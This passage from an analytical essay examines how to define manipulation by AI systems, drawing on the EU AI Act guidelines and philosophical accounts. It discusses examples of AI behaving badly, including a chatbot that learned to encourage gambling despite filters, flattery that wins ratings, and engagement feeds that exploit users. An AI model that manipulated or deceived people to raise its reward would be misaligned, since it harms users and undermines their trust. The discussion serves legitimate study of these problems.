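Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act joins process and outcome in law. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

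1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

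The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique through the changed behaviour to the harm. In principle, this requirement handles the sound-argument case in the fourth reply, but a regulator would still have to find evidence for the link.

Applied to some of the systems discussed so far, the test would probably give these results:

| System | Prohibited technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Banned by Article 5(1)(a)? |
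|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor that explains fractions | No | No | No | No |
| News app that reports accurately on a war | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Health app that invents lung damage | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Probably not |
| Therapy chatbot that learned to encourage gambling | Probably | Probably | Likely | Probably |
| Feed that exploits reluctance to abandon a series | Arguably | Arguably | Seldom, for any one user | Unclear |

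The test clears both the tutor and the news app, which a definition based on incentives and outcomes could not do. It probably also clears the health app, because the false diagnosis does most people good. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, applications that aren't reasonably likely to cause significant harm in principle fall outside the ban. Other laws may still apply to them, including EU rules on data protection and online platforms.

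The guidelines separate manipulation from what they call lawful persuasion. As DLA Piper summarises them, a system may appeal to both reason and emotion if it explains its objectives and how it works. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences. The exemption therefore again raises the question of what people must know. People could also dispute whether it covers feeds, because a company can describe every click, even by someone who wishes they could stop, as a preference.

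The ban also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The companion chatbot that openly makes people feel guilty for leaving could therefore meet the condition on techniques. It probably wouldn't meet the condition on harm, because losing half an hour is hardly a significant harm.

The training reward is not one of the four conditions, but it might be evidence. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence, alter or control behaviour. A regulator could argue that a system rewarded for minutes watched objectively aims to keep people watching. By the same argument, a tutor aims to change what students believe, so the regulator would still need the other conditions.

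Most of the systems in this debate learned their behaviour without anyone intending it, and the guidelines address this directly. A provider need not have meant to manipulate or deceive anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban still applies unless the manipulation is incidental *and* the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. (The guidelines make a similar allowance for chatbots that state falsehoods by mistake, if the provider has warned users that this can happen.)

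It is unclear what would count as appropriate steps. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful habits despite safety examples and a filter, and public tests often missed the problem. A company in that position would have taken reasonable-looking precautions and passed its checks. It is harder to say whether the result was also "incidental", because the chatbot produced it reliably and the ratings rewarded it.

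Requiring significant harm makes it hard to cover large numbers of small harms. To judge significance, the guidelines look at how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. But the Future of Privacy Forum adds that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. Suppose ten million people each lose 20 minutes of sleep a night because of a feed. Together they lose more than three million hours a night, but perhaps no single user could show significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately studied effects below the legal threshold, partly because minor harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

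The law needs a baseline too, because its test depends on what people would "otherwise" have decided. The most natural reading is that the baseline is the same system without the technique, such as the same videos without the devices that make viewers reluctant to abandon a series. A court would then not have to guess what people would do in a world without feeds, but it would first have to decide which features of the feed were the manipulative technique and which were ordinary storytelling.

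## Do the added conditions solve the problem or move it elsewhere?

Researchers add covertness and harm to the incentive definition to separate the maths tutor from the compulsive feed. The revised definition solves the problem only if it meets three requirements. It must correctly classify the cases people already agree about. An auditor must be able to apply it without first deciding whether the system is manipulative. The auditor must also be able to measure what it refers to, at least roughly, in a real system.

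### Eight cases

The table compares four definitions with ordinary judgement, though readers may dispute some of those judgements. In all eight cases, the influence raises the system's reward. It counts as covert if the person doesn't know what method the system is using on them, and as harmful if it leaves them worse off than if the same system hadn't used that method.

| Is it manipulative? | Ordinary judgement | Incentive alone | With covertness | With harm | With both |
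|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor that picks exercises to help students learn | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Therapy chatbot that encourages gambling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that adds compliments to bare answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feed that shows misleading headlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companion chatbot that openly makes users feel guilty for leaving | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
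| App that shows smokers graphic pictures of diseased lungs | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Health app that invents lung damage so that smokers quit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feed that picks a video at random and happens to keep an insomniac awake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer is least certain for the graphic pictures. Carroll and colleagues note that such pictures give people no new information, but don't consider them clearly manipulative.

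The incentive definition agrees with ordinary judgement in five of the eight cases, but only because it classes every case as manipulative. Adding either covertness or harm as a condition also gives five, and adding both gives four. The kinds of mistake are more informative than these totals, which don't show how often each definition would fail in practice because the list favours awkward cases. The incentive definition alone wrongly includes three systems and misses none. With both conditions added, it wrongly includes only one but misses the flatterer, the guilt trip and the invented diagnosis. Each added requirement can only narrow the definition, so it reduces overgeneration but risks excluding real manipulation.

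Reading the conditions differently removes some of these mistakes but creates others. If a system is covert only when it hides its goal, rather than its method, the tutor is correctly no longer covert. But neither is the health app, because its users know that it wants them to quit. The flatterer counts as harmful if its answer is compared with a good explanation instead of a bare answer. But if the baseline is always the best answer a system could have given, most decent tutors count as harmful too.

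Counting process harm would correct the verdict on the health app. According to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), deception and a lack of transparency always involve a high level of process harm. But then all covert influence would count as harmful, so the covertness and harm conditions would no longer be independent, and a tutor whose methods nobody understands would count as harmful.

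Each of these adjustments is reasonable by itself. But an auditor who chooses between them by checking which one gives the expected verdict is relying on a prior judgement about manipulation, and the definition adds nothing to that judgement.

### Harm done by accident

The error in the last row of the table remains however covertness or harm is interpreted. The row is based on an argument in Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper about the strictest definition one can build from their axes without using intent, which covers covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. A system that learns by trial and error sometimes tries random actions, and some of those will fit the definition. Carroll and colleagues think this makes the definition "somewhat too lax", because the system acted harmfully by accident and doesn't do so consistently.

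If one video in a thousand keeps insomniacs awake, a feed that makes ten million recommendations a day and chooses 1% of them at random will show about 100 such videos a day by chance. Few people would call the feed manipulative if it otherwise avoided those videos. But if it learned to show them 50,000 times a day, chance couldn't explain the increase, because even a feed that chose everything at random would show them only about 10,000 times.

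An auditor with access to the logs could make this comparison without a theory of machine intention. The comparison resembles Krueger and colleagues' standard for revealed incentives. It corrects only the last row, since the tutor also picks helpful exercises more often than chance would. It applies to a system's pattern of behavior, not to single acts. A viewer who lost a night's sleep to a video couldn't tell whether the feed had learned to show it or had picked it at random, and the harm would be the same in both cases.

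Trial and error is not entirely accidental, because someone decided to experiment on people and keep whatever worked. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the most successful one. The owner may want only more sales, but the winning version may contain a well-known manipulative trick that nobody intended and that was kept because it worked. Carroll and colleagues say that designers remain responsible for making a system safe, however unpredictable it becomes.

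### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing preferences gives the most serious reason to think the conditions only move the problem. In its formal model, Bob's conspiracy feed and Diana's AI trainer are identical.

Adding a harm condition doesn't help, because the harm depends on whose scores we use. The feed's first step makes Bob worse off by 110 on the original Bob's scores, but better off by 200 on the converted Bob's. Likewise, the trainer makes Diana worse off on tired Diana's scores but better off on energetic Diana's. We can call the feed harmful and the trainer helpful only if we use the earlier Bob's scores and the later Diana's, and nothing in the model justifies this choice.

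Adding a covertness condition does not solve the problem either. One can add a variable for whether the person knows what the system is doing, but both stories work whether or not the person knows. Bob may see that the feed is full of conspiracy theories, and Diana may know why her phone is buzzing.

All this is a problem only if it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, which Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. They rate how acceptable each objective's behaviour is, labelling the conversion of Bob undesirable but putting a question mark beside the nudging of Diana, and they warn that readers may disagree. A reader who thinks Diana is entitled to stay on her sofa when she is tired can treat the two cases alike.

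Clearer pairs are easy to invent, though. An adult might resent reading lessons at first but later be glad of them, and a recruit might resist a cult at first but later be glad to have joined. These cases can have the same scores as Bob and Diana, but hardly anyone would judge the two cases the same way.

The model leaves out the information that separates the stories. For example, conspiracy theories are mostly false, and exercise usually does people good. An analyst could distinguish Bob's feed from Diana's trainer by adding a variable for the accuracy of a person's beliefs. Someone would then have to judge what is true, but that is often easier than judging which version of a person has authority over the other.

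Accuracy is less useful when a feed changes someone's tastes, because a person who gives up hiking for opera hasn't made a factual mistake. Carroll and colleagues point out that any choice of posts will influence the user, so a social media company has to decide whether its system should steer people towards or away from particular hobbies, travel interests and political parties. Moving the problem can therefore make it easier in some cases and leave it as hard as before in others.

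### Do narrower questions produce more agreement?

Even if a judgement is unavoidable, it may help to split it into narrower questions, such as "Does the user know what the system is doing?" and "Is the user worse off?" This is an improvement on the vague question "Is this manipulative?" if people answer the narrower questions more consistently, or if experiments can answer some of them.

Researchers who build tools for detecting manipulation have measured how far people agree on the broad question. For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 17 college students labelled dialogues from film scripts, with three students judging each dialogue. All three agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues in the final set, or 73%. Their agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled conversations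 between several people, and their agreement was 0.429. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

Scores like these usually count as moderate. They may understate agreement about everyday conversation, because Wang and colleagues had filtered the film scripts for dialogues likely to contain manipulation. GPT-4 did worse at that filtering stage, where the researchers accepted only 464 of the 1,378 dialogues it had flagged as manipulative.

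The students in both studies also had to name the techniques involved, which gives some evidence about narrower questions. In the film dialogues, a majority saw manipulation in about 70% of cases. At least two students named the same technique in about three-quarters of those cases, but the same weakness in the victim in only about a quarter. Missing labels don't always mean disagreement, because students could answer that they couldn't decide or that there was no victim. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogues, reports a score of 0.41 on a similar scale for identifying which of 11 techniques someone had used.

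Narrower questions therefore didn't obviously produce more agreement. But picking from a list of 11 techniques is harder than answering yes or no, and a definition might break manipulation into other parts besides technique. None of these figures shows whether people would agree about what a user knows or whether the user is worse off.

Numerical ratings raise a different problem, because human and AI raters may agree only modestly. In *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues involving language models for manipulation. Some people's scores ranged from 0 to 120, while most of the AI judge's fell between 20 and 40. The researchers rescaled each person's scores and the AI judge's scores to have the same average and spread. The correlation between human and AI scores was then 0.459, which the researchers call strong evidence of consistency. That is clearly better than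 chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

The adjustment also removes differences in how strict people are. That is sensible for comparing rankings, but a definition has to set a boundary between persuasion and manipulation. Two people could rank every dialogue in the same order and still classify half of them differently because they draw the line in different places.

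Combining narrow answers can also add disagreement. If two auditors agree on each of three conditions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time. They will sometimes reach the same verdict despite disagreeing on a condition, because a system is cleared unless it meets all three. When their verdicts differ, they can at least see where they disagree. Two auditors who disagree about the flatterer, for example, may accept the same facts but have compared it with different baselines. A regulator could then settle the disagreement for everyone by choosing a baseline, even if the choice is partly arbitrary.

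The case for narrower questions is stronger when experiments can answer them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions and measured how much less persuasive it became, without asking anyone to label it manipulative. Randomised trials can estimate whether people are worse off on average, once someone has chosen what to compare and which outcomes matter.

Agreement wouldn't prove that people were right. Klenk imagines an AI system that changes its users' views about manipulation until they accept being tricked as legitimate persuasion, at which point they might agree perfectly. This is a particular worry for approval training, because the system learns from the reactions of the same people it influences.

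### Influence that isn't meant to reveal reasons

On Klenk's own account, the "indifference view", an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect on a person and the aim of revealing reasons to them does not explain the choice of method. The manipulator may plan carefully and even mean well, but uses whatever method works.

The aim need not be anyone's intention. The main example in Klenk (2024, in *Rethinking Manipulation*) is YouTube's "watch next" feature, whose function is to keep people watching. When the feature recommends an extremist video, that function does not explain the choice in terms of reasons a person might have for watching it. The same approach covers a subscription that is hard to cancel, because the function of its design is to keep customers, whatever its designers intended.

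This view does well on several cases that the added conditions got wrong. Guilt trips can be manipulative even if they are obvious, and the invented diagnosis is manipulative even if it saves lives. Compliments that win ratings also count as manipulation, but accidental influence doesn't, because it has no aim. Whether the graphic pictures are manipulative depends on whether the app chose them to make a real danger vivid or only because they worked.

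However, engagement training brings the overgeneration problem back. Training makes an output more likely because that output raised the score. If the score is minutes watched, the same incentive explains why the system shows a maths lecture and why it shows a conspiracy video. An incentive-based definition therefore counts a service that keeps people watching by teaching them geometry as manipulative, even if its viewers learn a lot and are glad of it.

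Approval training has the same result. The tutoring chatbot described earlier did reveal reasons, but only because explanations earned it better ratings. Klenk discusses a similar human case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes. Klenk thinks this politician is still manipulative, so consistency seems to require calling the tutor manipulative too. Klenk warns that generative AI might turn out to be "necessarily manipulative", which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

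One possible solution is to consider why the designers chose the reward. If they rewarded good ratings because they believed that students give good ratings to clear explanations, then an aim of revealing reasons does help explain the chatbot's output. But a feed company could claim that it rewards clicks because clicks show what people have reason to read. To decide which company to believe, we have to judge how well each reward tracks good reasons.

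Klenk also suggests a practical test: compare what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. If the two differ, that is a sign of indifference. The tutor passes, because a system built to reveal reasons would also explain the answer, and the flatterer fails. But Gorin's politician would pass too, since an honest politician might give the same speech. The comparison therefore seems more useful as a test for AI systems than the definition it is meant to serve.

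To run the test, an auditor needs a second system, or at least a clear idea of how one would behave. Someone has to decide which reasons it should reveal and how fully, and Klenk says this ideal needs more work. The answer is fairly clear for fractions but not for a feed of comedy clips, because people who want to laugh may not be looking for reasons. Every effective joke might then count as a sign of manipulation, much like the problem Kenton and colleagues had with jokes and plot twists.

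### What people would choose if they knew more

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without referring to incentives or to how an influence works. Tarsney judges a statement by whether it leads people towards or away from the beliefs and choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if they have been given all the publicly available information relevant to a question and enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that they reason well.

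For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability that a person gives to "yes" before the statement, $p'$ the probability they give afterwards, and $q$ the probability they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In simplified form, a statement is deceptive if it tends to produce

$$|p' - q| > |p - q|.$$

Someone might think a medicine is 40% likely to work but would say 60% after studying the evidence. An advertisement that moves them to 55% isn't deceptive, even if it mentions only the good results. An advertisement that moves them to 30% or 85% is deceptive, because their estimate is then 30 or 25 points away from 60%, instead of 20.

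On this account, manipulation concerns choices instead of beliefs. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that, under semi-ideal conditions, they would consider worse than the one they would have chosen without the statement. Manipulation doesn't have to be covert, so the companion chatbot is manipulative if its user would endorse leaving on time, even if the guilt trip is obvious.

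Tarsney's account can also separate Bob from Diana, because it uses information that their shared model leaves out. The original Bob would probably not want to become a believer, even after reading the evidence about the conspiracy theories and thinking it over. Diana might well endorse the nudges after reading about exercise, even if she wouldn't welcome one while tired.

Some of the account's other results are odd. The invented diagnosis is deceptive about the smokers' lungs, but it isn't manipulative if they would endorse quitting. A guilt trip that gets someone to take their medicine is neither deceptive nor manipulative, as long as it contains nothing misleading. The account also considers only effects, so it doesn't distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. By this standard, a chatbot that gives the wrong bus time by mistake has deceived its user. So has a maths tutor that tells young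 children they can't take seven from three, because they would reject this if they knew about negative numbers.

Tarsney accepts a wide definition partly because he wants stricter standards for AI than for people. He argues that we tolerate much exaggeration from advertisers and politicians because we have learned to expect it and because people are roughly equally persuasive. AI systems may do more harm with the same mild tricks, since they can tailor messages to millions of people at once.

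Much then depends on who sets the semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney keeps them modest so that researchers could put people in them. This avoids a difficulty that Carroll and colleagues raise about more demanding ideals, such as a perfectly informed and impartial observer, whose state of mind nobody can reach. But nobody can read everything relevant to immigration policy, so someone has to select the material, put it in order and decide how much time is enough. The public internet also contains many conspiracy theories, and Bob might come to believe them if his reading list includes them all.

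Researchers could check how much these decisions matter by giving similar people different reading lists. If the lists lead to nearly the same opinions, the choice of list hardly matters. But if people who read one list give a claim a 40% chance of being true and people who read another give it 70%, a chatbot that moves someone from 50% to 60% would count as deceptive judged by the first list and helpful judged by the second.

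In principle, the account is easy to test by recording people's beliefs at the start, after they have used the system, and after a long period of study. Tarsney thinks this is "not remotely realistic" at scale, because testing even one model would take thousands of hours of people's work and companies can cheaply produce many variants of each model. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues mention a less laborious approach: ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. This consults people when they aren't scrolling, though it gives them no new information. Carroll and colleagues add that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests.

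Tarsney proposes automating much of the work with "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other AI systems write and add missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the exact model, the prompt and the unedited output. The prompt might reveal nothing if a chatbot had learned its tricks in training, but a record of the model would let a defensive system look for patterns across that model's answers.

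These defensive systems would have to be neutral, and Tarsney is wary of letting governments or large technology companies attach critical notes to content they dislike. He would make them compulsory only with very strong assurances that their training was politically neutral, for instance because the feedback came from a random sample of the population. Otherwise, companies might adopt the systems voluntarily, or charities might offer them as browser plug-ins.

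One training method he suggests is to have people investigate a statement themselves and then rate how helpful the defensive system's comments were, which is a form of approval training. The investigation should make it harder for a misleading comment to get a good rating. But the system would still be rewarded for changing what its raters think, so it too would count as manipulative under the bare incentive definition.
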